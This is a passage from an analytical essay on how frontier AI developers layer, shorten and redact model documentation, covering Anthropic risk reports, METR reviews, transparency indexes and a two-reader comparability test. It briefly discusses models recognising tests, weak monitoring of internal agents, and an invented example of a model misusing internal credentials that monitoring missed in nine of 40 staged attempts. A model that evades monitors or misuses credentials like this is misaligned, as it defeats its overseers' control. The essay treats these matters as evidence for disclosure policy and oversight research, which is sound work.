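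Readers within a government need different levels of detail. Allison-Hope and Wallace think benchmark results are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers, which is a fair assumption about members of parliament. But an official at the AI Office who may have to restrict a model needs the scores, and under the EU's Code of Practice also gets sample outputs.

Separate documents for separate readers can also become inconsistent. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in late October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, remarked that its messaging to investors differs from its other rhetoric. A fund manager who reads only the prospectus and a researcher who reads only the system card could form different ideas of the same risk. Such inconsistencies are harder to introduce, deliberately or by accident, if each layer draws on one common set of entries.

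The list of readers probably shouldn't include people who only use a product built on the model. Google researchers designed a dataset documentation template, described below, for people who can decide how a dataset gets used and who have technical help available. For people who only use a product built on the data, they recommended different explanations, inside the product. The same approach seems right for frontier models, since someone asking a chatbot about a rash is unlikely to read a 300-page PDF first.

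### Shortening and withholding

A layer can be shortened or restricted, and the two kinds fail in different ways. A shortened layer, such as an executive summary, gives less detail, but readers can turn to the full version for more. A restricted layer withholds some material from some readers. For example, under the reader columns in the EU's Model Documentation Form, the AI Office gets an exact parameter count and a downstream provider gets a range.

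Readers can catch a misleading summary by checking it against the full document, but outsiders cannot check the public version of a restricted document against the original. A shortened layer therefore needs good references to the full text, and a restricted layer needs an independent reviewer who has read both versions and is free to describe the differences. Many frontier documents are both shortened and restricted. For example, Anthropic's public risk report opens with a summary of a text from which the company had already removed passages.

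### Telescopes, periscopes and microscopes

The best-developed scheme for shortened layers comes from dataset documentation. For *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) spent two years writing 22 cards with 12 teams at a large technology company. Both experts and outsiders told them that documents meant to create transparency were opaque. When they asked 30 in-house experts for examples of excellent documentation, none could offer one, though they had many bad examples.

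The solution was to break every topic into at least three questions at different levels of detail. Telescope questions apply to any dataset and are usually answered with yes, no or checkboxes. Periscope questions cover particulars, such as size, sources or summary statistics. Microscope questions cover the reasoning behind human decisions. The three appear side by side in a row, with detail increasing from left to right, so a reader can go down the first column for an overview or across a row for depth.

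The scheme carries over to models easily. Here it is for an invented model that gives advice on medicines:

| Level | Question | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Telescope | Has the developer tested the model's advice on medicines? | Yes |
| Periscope | On what, and with what result? | 400 questions; a wrong dose in 22 answers (5.5%), mostly for children |
| Microscope | Why release it with this fault, and what should users do about it? | Few paediatric questions in training; a fix would have delayed the release by two months; do not use for children's doses |

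Pushkarna and colleagues report that telescopes were the easiest questions to answer and the least useful. Periscopes let readers judge quickly whether a dataset would suit them. Microscopes were the hardest to fill in, because staff had to put into words things they had never written down, but both readers and writers used them to assess risk. Software can often fill in periscopes, and more accurately than people do, but it can't easily supply the reasons behind a decision.

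Readers can easily compare yes-or-no answers across developers but learn little from them. The explanations are much more informative but can't be compared directly. The middle level is the best compromise, and template writers should be strictest there about units and conditions.

In the Data Cards template, the answer to a telescope question can also determine whether the writer has to answer the more detailed ones. Skipping them after a "no" saves time when the topic is irrelevant, but it also gives a developer who would rather not discuss children's doses a reason to answer "no". For any question touching safety, a template should require a sentence explaining a "no".

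### What studies of readers found

There is little evidence on whether layers help. Pushkarna and colleagues relied mainly on watching teams at work, plus a focus group of nine outsiders and a survey asking 191 employees which of 31 topics mattered most. One case suggests why the deeper levels matter. A team documenting a set of 30,000 images recorded that annotators had marked nearly 40% of age labels as "unknown". Reviewers couldn't tell from that figure alone whether this was acceptable, and their questions led the team back to how annotators had decided what to call unknown.

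In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) tested a way to add depth by letting readers explore the model instead of giving them more text. They interviewed 30 people in two studies. In the first, ten specialists in machine learning, language processing and ethics each spent an hour with three mock-ups describing a small model that classifies text as positive or negative. One was a standard card in the 2019 style, one was a report of the model's results on subsets of data, and one was an interactive card where the reader could upload data, type in sentences or define a new group to test. In the second study, analysts who use such models without formal training in them tried a working prototype.

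The specialists complained about jargon in all three. One thought a standard card looked like the summary of an academic paper, and another doubted that ordinary readers would know which questions to ask. Several wanted the card to suggest which groups to examine and why a result mattered. Making the card interactive did not remove the need for this guidance, and one participant found it hard to tell that the card was interactive. Crisan and colleagues concluded that plain language, visual cues and warnings did much to help readers, including in the parts of a card that were not interactive.

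People tend to over-trust automated systems, and Crisan and colleagues also worried that a friendlier card might make this worse. They recommend encouraging what they call productive scepticism. In practice this means placing the warning where readers form an opinion and giving them some way to test it.

None of this applies straightforwardly to frontier models. A sentiment classifier does one job, so a reader can learn something about it by typing in ten sentences, but ten prompts reveal almost nothing about whether a general-purpose model would help with a cyberattack. The researchers also deliberately left comparison between models out of the design. The newer test of a layered scheme, CRAI-MCF, used documents on language models, but its readers were all practitioners. Nobody seems to have timed investors or officials using a layered system card and checked what they got wrong.

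### How developers layer their documents in late 2026

Anthropic publishes the most layers. Its system cards open with an executive summary and run to hundreds of pages. Its separate *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, deals with catastrophic risk in 186 pages, with a summary of about four pages near the front. The report also covers unreleased models, which would have no system card. *Building trust in AI*, a post on the OECD's AI site, describes a third layer, the company's Transparency Hub, which gathers material on development, evaluations and enforcement against misuse in one place online. For governments, security teams and rival developers, Anthropic also issues threat intelligence reports on people it has caught misusing its models.

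OpenAI relies more on the launch page and the system card. Campsie and colleagues point out that the launch page for GPT-6 Astra calls it OpenAI's "most aligned model". The phrase leaves out what OpenAI compared, on which tests and by how much. To find out what the claim means, a reader has to read the card's section on alignment and then check the card's change log for later clarifications.

Google keeps the model card short and puts safety in a separate document, as with Gemini 4 Argon, whose model card and safety card Mowshowitz reviewed in October. Splitting the documents makes each one easier to read, but someone who opens only the model card may not realise that the other exists. The model card should therefore state the main safety finding in one sentence, with a link to the safety card beside it.

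Outside reviews form a further layer that no developer controls. Mowshowitz's reviews of individual cards can be as long as a book, and Campsie and colleagues describe him as effectively reconstructing the evidence and caveats for everybody else. He picks out different things than a company would. For example, the contents list of his *Anthropic Risk Report*, which reviews the August risk report, gives a heading to "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources", which Anthropic covers in section 5.2.5.

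### Following two claims down to their evidence

Many headings in Anthropic's risk report are complete claims, so the headings form a layer of their own. The third claim about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer doesn't want) is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Four claims beneath it support this conclusion. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and the training methods Anthropic used each make it "somewhat unlikely".

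Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, as long as they don't share a weakness. Suppose that each has a one in five chance of being wrong. If they fail independently, the chance that all four are wrong is

0.2⁴ = 0.0016,

or about one in 600. But if there is a 5% chance of some single fault that would defeat all four, the overall figure can't fall below 5%, however many arguments Anthropic adds. One candidate for a shared weakness is in the limitations, 29 pages after the claim. There Anthropic warns that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This would undermine the alignment assessment directly and, if it was true of earlier models, some of the experience with those as well. A reader who stops at the heading gets "very unlikely" without the doubt that most threatens it.

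The other claim is about speed. Anthropic's public report in August described a considerable speed-up of its research from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, sets that wording against the private version of the same report, which METR had read. Three things were missing from the public sentence:

- Anthropic's central estimate was just below two.
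- The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low.
- It also thought it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is 1.5% below two, a gap surely smaller than the error in any such estimate. The public sentence was accurate, but a reader would have pictured a figure more like 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

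The second missing caveat would have reassured people and the third would have worried them, so the omissions look less like spin than like the ordinary effect of shortening an uncertain estimate to a phrase. They still mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Secrecy doesn't explain the omissions very well either, since the private wording is now public, apparently through a review that Anthropic had the right to redact.

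### Rules for a sound summary

A summary sentence should do three things. It should cite the section that holds the evidence, keep the number together with the conditions that produced it, and keep the main doubt. Anthropic could have met the last two in about forty words:

> We estimate that AI makes our research slightly less than twice as fast. The estimate is more likely too high than too low, but the true figure could plausibly be above two.

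The rules apply to test results in the same way. Take an invented model that scores 61% on a set of virology questions on which human virologists score 52%. Here are two ways to summarise the result:

> Developer A: The model performs at a level comparable to experts on virology questions.

> Developer B: With safeguards off and web search on, the model scored 61% on 240 multiple-choice virology questions, compared with 52% for fifteen virologists without AI. Multiple-choice scores may overstate how much the model helps with real laboratory work (section 4.2).

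A's sentence would also fit a model that scored 50%, so readers can't use it to compare models. B's is about three times as long, but at that length a summary of 40 findings would still be only about 1,400 words, or about three pages.

The caveat is the hardest part to write, because every result has several. The most useful one to keep is the one that would change the reader's decision if it were true. For the virology score, it is that a model that answers questions well may not be much help in a laboratory. A reader choosing between two models would care more about the confidence interval, so B should have kept that too for those readers.

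These rules cover how a developer words its findings but not which findings it includes, so a company could follow them and still report only its best results. A template can limit this choice by giving the summary fixed slots, such as the worst result in each area of risk, any threshold the model crossed or came near, and any test the developer planned but did not run. An engineer or journalist could then compare the same slot in two summaries, knowing that neither company had chosen the topic.

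### Twenty-two system cards on trading cards

The most extreme shortening so far comes from Free Systems, where Campsie and colleagues set out in September 2026 to fit the most useful parts of a frontier release onto something the size of a Pokémon card. The 22 documents they had collected would take about 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Those they class as system cards average about 30,700 words, compared with less than 22,000 for the whole collection. Some of the documents are mostly capability benchmarks, while others give far more space to safety or the decision to release.

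The set has since grown to 28 cards from nine developers, and visitors to the website can compare models. The card for GPT-6 Astra is headed "CAP 99". It lists three strengths (reasoning, mathematics and agentic work) and a special ability called "Beyond the Ceiling". It then gives a two-sentence description and benchmark scores, beginning with 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models learn unfamiliar games. The card also records the word count of its source.

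Although the card is meant to be fun, it keeps some caveats. Its description includes the caveat that Astra's tests on business processes "still leave substantial work unfinished". The ARC-AGI-3 score is labelled "human-relative efficiency", so readers can at least see that 99.9 isn't a percentage of correct answers. But the shortened text lacks the detail needed to compare two cards. It omits the reasoning effort and number of attempts behind the score, and it gives no number for the unfinished business work.

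"CAP 99" is the riskiest item on the card. Campsie and colleagues complain that developers share little head-to-head evidence, so any single score across nine developers depends on someone's judgement about how to weigh different tests. Yet people will remember this score, because it is the largest figure on the card and looks the same on all 28 cards.

The project is still a useful test for template writers. If a team can't fit a model's main abilities and main failing onto a small card, the long document probably hasn't made them clear. Free Systems also wants readers to see what developers leave unreported, and a uniform card works well for this because a blank space on it is much easier to notice than a missing section in 300 pages.

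### Restricted layers for dangerous detail

Some material shouldn't be shared with every reader, even in brief. A full report on whether a model can help make a pathogen might include questions, correct answers and the prompts that got past its safeguards, which together would help an attacker. The industry's approach is to sort the detail into levels. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* dates its brief on reporting tiers for biological safety tests to 18 March 2025, between a taxonomy of such tests in December 2024 and a brief on biosafety thresholds two months later. This order is sensible because it moves from what to test, to how to report it, to which results should cause alarm.

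The next table illustrates how a developer might divide up one biological test among three groups. The division does not come from the Forum.

| Detail | Public | Vetted outside evaluator | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, number of questions, format | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score, uncertainty, human comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sample question | One, redacted | All | A random sample |
| Prompts, tools and number of attempts | Summary | In full | In full |
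| Prompts that defeated the safeguards | Number only | In full | On request |
| What the developer withheld, why, and who has it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row takes almost no work, and public readers depend on it more than on any other row. The one sample question for the public matches what the Forum asks for.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter have to publish a summary of their Model Report only if, and to the extent that, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary has to describe the results of the risk assessment and the safety measures at a high level. Companies may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They needn't publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

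This rule is weaker than it looks. The company itself initially decides whether publication is necessary, and "high level" could describe A's sentence about virology as easily as B's. The rule also doesn't require the company to tell the public what kind of material it removed. The AI Office has both versions and could object to a misleading summary, which is a real safeguard, but the public can't see it working.

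### When the withheld part changes the picture

METR has read the private versions of several risk reports, so it is one of the few sources of evidence on what public readers miss. In the spring, it saw a version of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 with five passages missing from the public version (METR, 2026). The August 2026 risk report was a bigger test of what public readers miss.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined for METR Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left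 out of the public version gave them a lower opinion of its monitoring than the public evidence alone would have.

The public version covered that subject at length, in an appendix on internal monitoring that starts on page 76, runs for at least seven pages, and includes a subsection on important limitations. An outsider who read all of it would still have come away with too favourable a view, because the examples that would have corrected it were elsewhere. A long public layer can therefore still be unfair, and readers can't detect selective omission from the text the way they can detect vagueness.

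Four of METR's assessments from 2026, including the misalignment review, show how much the terms of access matter:

| METR document | What METR saw | Power to withhold | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on four developers, February to March | Information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Redactions | Nothing important to the conclusions is missing, except where the report notes it |
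| Misalignment review, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact; it redacted nothing | Risk probably low; monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested |
| Automated research review, 5 November | Private risk report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had | Risk low; early warning threshold plausibly crossed |
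| Research acceleration assessment, 5 November | The same high level of access | The same | The main conclusions, without most of the best evidence |

The pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), shows the simplest remedy. METR posted the executive summary separately from the full text and put a statement at the top about whether any redaction mattered, so that people who read only the summary know how much to worry about the redactions.

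METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows a limit of this remedy. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR responded with a table of the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their content. Anthropic's reason is difficult for outsiders to judge, because the redactions would look the same whether it wanted to avoid speeding up a dangerous race or to protect its trade secrets.

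The loss is greater when the evidence is ambiguous. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. One trusted reader could confirm a single clear measurement for everyone, but when experts disagree about what the evidence means, the public needs more of them to see it. Cotra (2026) argues more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify. Talk of "auditing" is therefore premature, she argues, and nobody can build safety standards on judgements they can't inspect.

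The counterargument is that a private reader is much better than none. Without METR, outsiders would not have known that the withheld examples counted against the monitoring. Cotra's argument seems right for the long run, since a field can't develop methods if only a few people can see the data. But for a document due next month, the choice is usually whether an independent reader sees the restricted layer.

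A template can make the outside reader's review more useful by requiring the developer to name who has seen the full version and say whether the developer could veto what they published. A veto matters even when nobody uses it, because people who see one favourable review can't know whether the developer blocked a worse one. The outside reader should also state whether the withheld material makes the picture better or worse than the public version suggests. METR's remark about monitoring did this without revealing any examples.

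Developers can often release a count where they can't release a case. An invented entry on monitoring might read:

> We staged 40 attempts by a model to misuse internal credentials. Our monitoring missed nine, including two that a human reviewer had looked at. We withhold the methods because a model or an attacker could copy them. An outside evaluator has read all 40 transcripts and could publish its findings without our approval.

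## Checking whether documents have become comparable

A template's author can test it by giving finished documents to two people and asking each to compare the models independently. If the two comparisons match, other readers could probably make the same comparison. Most published audits only count the fields that a document covers, which takes less work.

### A test with two readers

The test takes five steps:

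1. Collect documents from several developers, including some that they wrote before the template appeared, to serve as a baseline.
2. Write a coding guide, which is a set of rules for scoring each field, with examples of borderline entries.
3. Have two readers score every document without conferring, and measure how often they agree. Where they disagree, rewrite the rule and try it on documents that neither has seen.
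4. Ask each reader to build a comparison table. For every pair of models and every field, the reader writes how the models differ, or that no comparison is possible and why.
5. Count the comparisons in which both readers reached the same conclusion about the models. "No comparison possible" counts as a failure.

A guide's rules for "Known limitations" might look like this, with invented entries for a model that gives advice on medicines:

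| Code | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No entry | (blank) |
| W | The developer withholds the entry and explains why | "We withhold the failure cases because they would help attackers." |
| 1 | The entry would be true of any language model | "The model may sometimes be inaccurate." |
| 2 | The entry names a task or group on which the model fails | "The model often gets children's doses wrong." |
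| 3 | The entry adds a rate and the conditions of the test | "It gave a wrong dose in 22 of 400 answers, mostly for children." |

The guide also has to specify which headings count as the same field, even across documents from one company. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) sorted its safety measurements into abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities. Five months later, the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) sorted them into malicious use and loss of control, and assessed dual-use capabilities separately. If one reader treats "abuse potential" and "malicious use" as the same field and another doesn't, they will disagree about every entry under either heading.

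Percentage agreement can make a guide look better than it is. Suppose that 95% of documents state a licence, and that two careless readers each mark "present" at random 95% of the time. They would agree in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the readers agreed on 92% of licence entries, kappa would be (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16, close to the 0 expected by chance.

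Even when the scoring goes well, the results in the comparison table can be poor. Suppose a trial has four documents and ten fields. Four documents make six pairs, so each reader makes 60 comparisons. The developers have filled in 36 of the 40 entries, so the documents are 90% complete, and the readers agree on the scores for 38 of the 40. But the readers reach the same conclusion in only 18 of the 60 comparisons, so the documents are only 30% comparable.

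The template's author can tell what to change from the reasons for the 42 failures. If developers left entries out, the field should be compulsory. If they answered different questions, the field's definition is too loose. If they used different methods, the template should ask for test conditions, and if the differences were within chance, it should ask for the number of test questions. Adding fields might fix the first problem but none of the others.

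Someone who read the documents one at a time would miss most of these problems. Reuel and colleagues could detect differences between test set-ups, and disagreements between organisations reporting on the same model, only after putting all the sources into one schema.

### Headings on 100 model cards

For the AI Transparency Atlas, published in December 2025, Mamirov and colleagues read 100 model cards on Hugging Face and the documents for five frontier models: Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. They found 947 different section names, about nine per document. After grouping similar names with software, they counted 97 names for usage, 52 for evaluation, 38 for training and 8 for licences.

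Some of this variety is harmless, since "License" and "Licensing" clearly mean the same thing. Sections with the same heading but different contents are a worse problem. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) sorted the contents of the "Uses" sections on Hugging Face by theme. About 58% described what the model was for, 25% gave practical instructions such as how to install it, and 8% covered misuse. A template that standardized the heading but not the question the section should answer would reduce the 97 names to one and leave the sections as hard to compare as before.

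Mamirov and colleagues also graded each card's coverage of 11 topics as detailed, mentioned only, or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation and 60% covered bias, often in a sentence or two, and about 20% covered interpretability. The paper gives no rate of agreement between readers, so whether a topic was graded "detailed" or "mentioned only" may depend on who graded it.

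According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), reports by outside testers also vary in template, content and style by audit, auditor and developer, and system cards often mention these testers without explaining their methods.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. "Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

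The team contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write reports addressing each indicator. For six others, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, the team compiled reports from public sources with the help of an AI agent. Two members separately scored each company on every indicator and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores, up from 85.3% in 2024. They settled the rest by discussion, then sent every company its draft scores and invited corrections.

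The corrections added 9.7 points to the average company's score, so the average was about 31 before them. If the scorers awarded points at that rate, they would agree by chance about 57% of the time (0.31² + 0.69² ≈ 0.57). Kappa would then be about (0.894 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.75, which is good agreement for a long list of judgements about company documents.

The final average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Readers could therefore compare which companies published test results much more easily than they could compare the results.

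The Index has now run for three years, but its method has changed each time:

| Edition | Indicators | Companies | Who prepared the reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The original 100 | 10 | The Index team | 37 |
| 2024 | The same 100 | 14 | The companies | 58 |
| 2025 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 13 | 7 companies; the team for the other 6 | 41 |

The rise in 2024 came largely from letting companies submit information that they had never published. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because four of the 13 companies were new to the Index, and they averaged 21.5. The overall average fell by 17 points, but the average for the nine companies scored in both years fell by only five or six.

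Stricter indicators may explain part of that smaller fall. A company used to earn a point for any rough description of several abilities, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for. The share of contacted companies that participated also dropped from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, and Anthropic and Mistral wrote theirs in 2024 but not in 2025.

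The best evidence of a real decline is in individual answers. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 and gave no answer in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported training on 1.2 trillion tokens, then stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for Llama 4. Keeping a core of fields unchanged when a template is revised, and reporting their scores separately, would make such comparisons easier.

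### How xAI scored both 80% and 14

The Atlas and the Index came out in the same month but score xAI very differently. The Atlas places it among the leaders, with about 80% of the available marks, while the Index places it joint last, with 14 out of 100.

The 80% is for the company, while the 14 is for Grok 3 alone. But Mamirov and colleagues also publish a dashboard with section scores for individual models, including Grok 3. Applying the Atlas weights to those scores gives Grok 3 a total of 75.5, so the gap remains when both figures are for the same model. The next table sets each Atlas section beside the nearest part of the Index.

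| Atlas section (weight) | Atlas score for Grok 3 | Nearest part of the Index | Index score for Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Details (15) | 90% | Model Information | 0% |
| Model Inputs and Outputs (6) | 100% | Model Information | 0% |
| Model Data (15) | 60% | Data Acquisition; Data Properties | 0%; 0% |
| Implementation and Sustainability (5) | 40% | Compute | 11% |
| Intended Use (10) | 50% | Acceptable Use Policy | 60% |
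| Critical Risk (20) | 100% | Risks | 0% |
| Safety Evaluation (25) | 64% | Risks | 0% |
| Risk Mitigations (4) | 100% | Model Mitigations | 0% |

Differences in weighting explain none of the gap between the Atlas and Index scores, even though the Atlas puts 45 of its 100 points on risk and safety evaluation. If all eight Atlas sections counted equally, Grok 3 would still score 75.5. If the Atlas weights were applied to the Index percentages in the table, Grok 3 would score 5 × 0.11 + 10 × 0.60 ≈ 7, half its Index score.

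The choice of topics matters a little more. The Index has 22 indicators on topics the Atlas mostly leaves out: how people use the model, its wider impact, monitoring after release and the company's accountability. xAI scored zero on all 22. Without them it would have 14 points out of 78, or 18%, still far below 75.5%.

Most of the gap comes from differences in how the Index and the Atlas award points. The Index has a single indicator for basic model properties, and a company must disclose its model's inputs, outputs, size, components and architecture to get it. In the Atlas, a company that states only that its model reads and writes text can get two points for inputs and two for outputs. According to the Atlas paper, superficial statements score lower than detailed ones, but the dashboard's published method gives full marks whenever the information is present.

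The evidence also differs. The Index requires a company to test its model for risks before release and publish the results when the model is released. xAI didn't do this for Grok 3. According to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI published its first model card in August 2025. That card, the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), covered the next model. Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025) reported that Grok 4 had gone on sale in July without a card.

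It is therefore odd that Grok 3 gets full marks for Critical Risk in the Atlas. To produce the scores, software searches the web for each topic and three language models vote on whether the results cover it. The search probably picked up pages about other Grok models or by other organisations. A vote can't correct that kind of mistake, because all three models read the same search results. Wan and colleagues had the same problem with their own agent. It found information that people had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, but it also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, and an expert had to check everything.

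xAI's score on the Index would probably be higher if the company had written its own report. Reports by companies scored about twice as high as those the team compiled, partly because companies added information that wasn't public. Some of that difference must come from the kind of company that agrees to take part. Even if the whole of it applied to xAI, doubling 14 gives 28.

A difference in strictness alone would leave the companies in the same order, but the order changes:

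| Model | Index | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 68 |
| Meta's Llama 4 | 31 | 77.5 |
| xAI's Grok 3 | 14 | 75.5 |

Google comes first of the three in the Index and last in the Atlas. Two other ratings of xAI are closer to the Index's, although they measure different things. ARI, a US policy group, scored seven models on 21 metrics and put xAI's Grok-2 last, with 19.4 out of 100. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades safety practices as well as disclosure, gave xAI a D and ranked it fourth of eight companies.

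The Index is the better guide for a buyer who wants to know what xAI had disclosed about Grok 3. The Atlas score is closer to a count of the topics that a web search can connect with the model's name. Both audits measure how much information exists, not whether a reader could use it to compare Grok 3 with another model.

### What a completeness score can show

A completeness score is useful for finding gaps. Across the 50 models in the Atlas, deception tests account for 148 lost points, hallucination tests for 124 and child safety tests for 116. Each topic is worth four points, all or nothing, so 37 models had no information on deception, 31 had none on hallucinations and 29 had none on child safety. A regulator deciding which fields to make compulsory could start with these topics. Reuel and colleagues found a similar gap in the documentation of the tests themselves. The median benchmark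 in their collection had three of its 28 descriptive fields filled in (10.7%).

The score is much less reliable as a measure of honesty. Many medical journals ask authors to submit a completed checklist from CONSORT, a reporting standard for randomised trials. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) compared 12 such checklists with the published papers. Six were the wrong version, and only one of the other six matched its paper on all six items examined. One team ticked the item on how it kept upcoming treatment assignments hidden, but its paper said only that someone had picked a card blindly. The sample is tiny, but the errors got through even though these journals publish the checklists for anyone to check.

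An honest and complete document can also be of little use. Grok 4 has 100% for Safety Evaluation on the Atlas dashboard. Yet AI Lab Watch points out that the framework xAI published with the Grok 4 card treated the risk of misalignment as acceptable if the model's dishonesty rate was below 50% on a test called MASK. Few readers would find that reassuring, and AI Lab Watch argues that the test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The Atlas has no way to lower a score for such weaknesses.

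A high score on the Index does not make an entry comparable. In its report for the Index, IBM gave its model's scores on a test called ATTAQ for seven kinds of harm, including 0.87 for deception. The entry is precise and deserves the point, but readers can compare the scores only with those of models that someone has run on ATTAQ. IBM also labels the scores Granite 3.0, although the Index assessed the company on Granite 3.3.

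Scorers also have to decide how to treat missing information when a company explains why it is missing. The Index now gives a point to a company that lacks a figure, such as its energy use, if it names the supplier that has it. It gives no point for a general claim of secrecy, which is sensible, since Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with the same statement that the information was proprietary. A coding guide that labelled both kinds of answer "withheld" would lose this distinction.

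A completeness score should appear beside the comparability figure from the two-reader test. Some entries should also be spot-checked against the original test records, because two readers can agree about an entry that is false.

### Whether templates improve reporting

Hugging Face supplies an optional template for model cards, but the cards on its site still use dozens of different headings for the same topic. This shows only that an optional template doesn't produce uniform documents.

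Liang and colleagues examined how much of the standard model card developers on Hugging Face filled in. In October 2022 the site held 74,970 models, of which about 43% had a card. Of those 32,111 cards, 74% had a section on training, 17% on limitations, 15% on evaluation and 2% on environmental impact. Tools that train a model and automatically produce part of its card wrote 542 of the 639 environmental sections. A person may have written the other 97, which appear in 0.3% of all cards. This suggests that template authors could have training software fill in facts such as hardware and energy use.

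Reporting may have improved since then. More than 90% of the cards that Mamirov and colleagues read in 2025 had evaluation metrics, compared with 47% of the 100 most downloaded cards in 2022. But Liang and colleagues got the 2022 figure by searching for keywords, while Mamirov and colleagues graded a small selection of cards, so some of the difference may come from the method.

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment, now mainly of historical interest. In November 2022 one of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the change with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

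Liang and colleagues added the cards in two batches a week apart. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group. In the second, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the control group. They suggest that Thanksgiving hid an effect in the first batch. That isn't very convincing, because the holiday fell within three weeks of both batches and would have affected the control models too.

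Even a clear result would provide little evidence about templates. The experiment measured downloads, and a longer card could attract more of them without being accurate or comparable. One skilled person also wrote all the cards, whereas a template depends on hundreds of reluctant people to fill it in.

Simple comparisons between companies can also mislead. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored 11.2 points higher on the 2025 Index than those that didn't, but the Code's Model Documentation Form probably doesn't explain the gap. The Code came out in July 2025, after companies and the Index team had prepared the reports, and Wan and colleagues believe it had no influence on the scores. Companies that were already more open were apparently more likely to sign.

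The Index provides some evidence that examples help. In 2025 Wan and colleagues gave companies a sample answer for every indicator for the first time, and the answers became more alike. Nearly all of IBM's copied the format of the samples. The team was judging its own template and had also made its instructions more specific, but a sample answer takes so little effort that it is worth including anyway.

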